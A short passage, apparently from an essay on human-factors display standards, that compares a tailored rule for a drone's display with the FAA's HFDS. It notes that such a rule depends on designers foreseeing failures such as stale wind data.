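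This is much longer than the HFDS rule and applies to far fewer systems. A standards body could hardly write one for every product, but it could require each project to write its own, as the FAA already expects when it tailors the HFDS for a contract. The weak point is the list of failures, because the drone's designers would include old wind data only if someone had thought of it. A display that met the rule might still hide a failure that nobody had foreseen.
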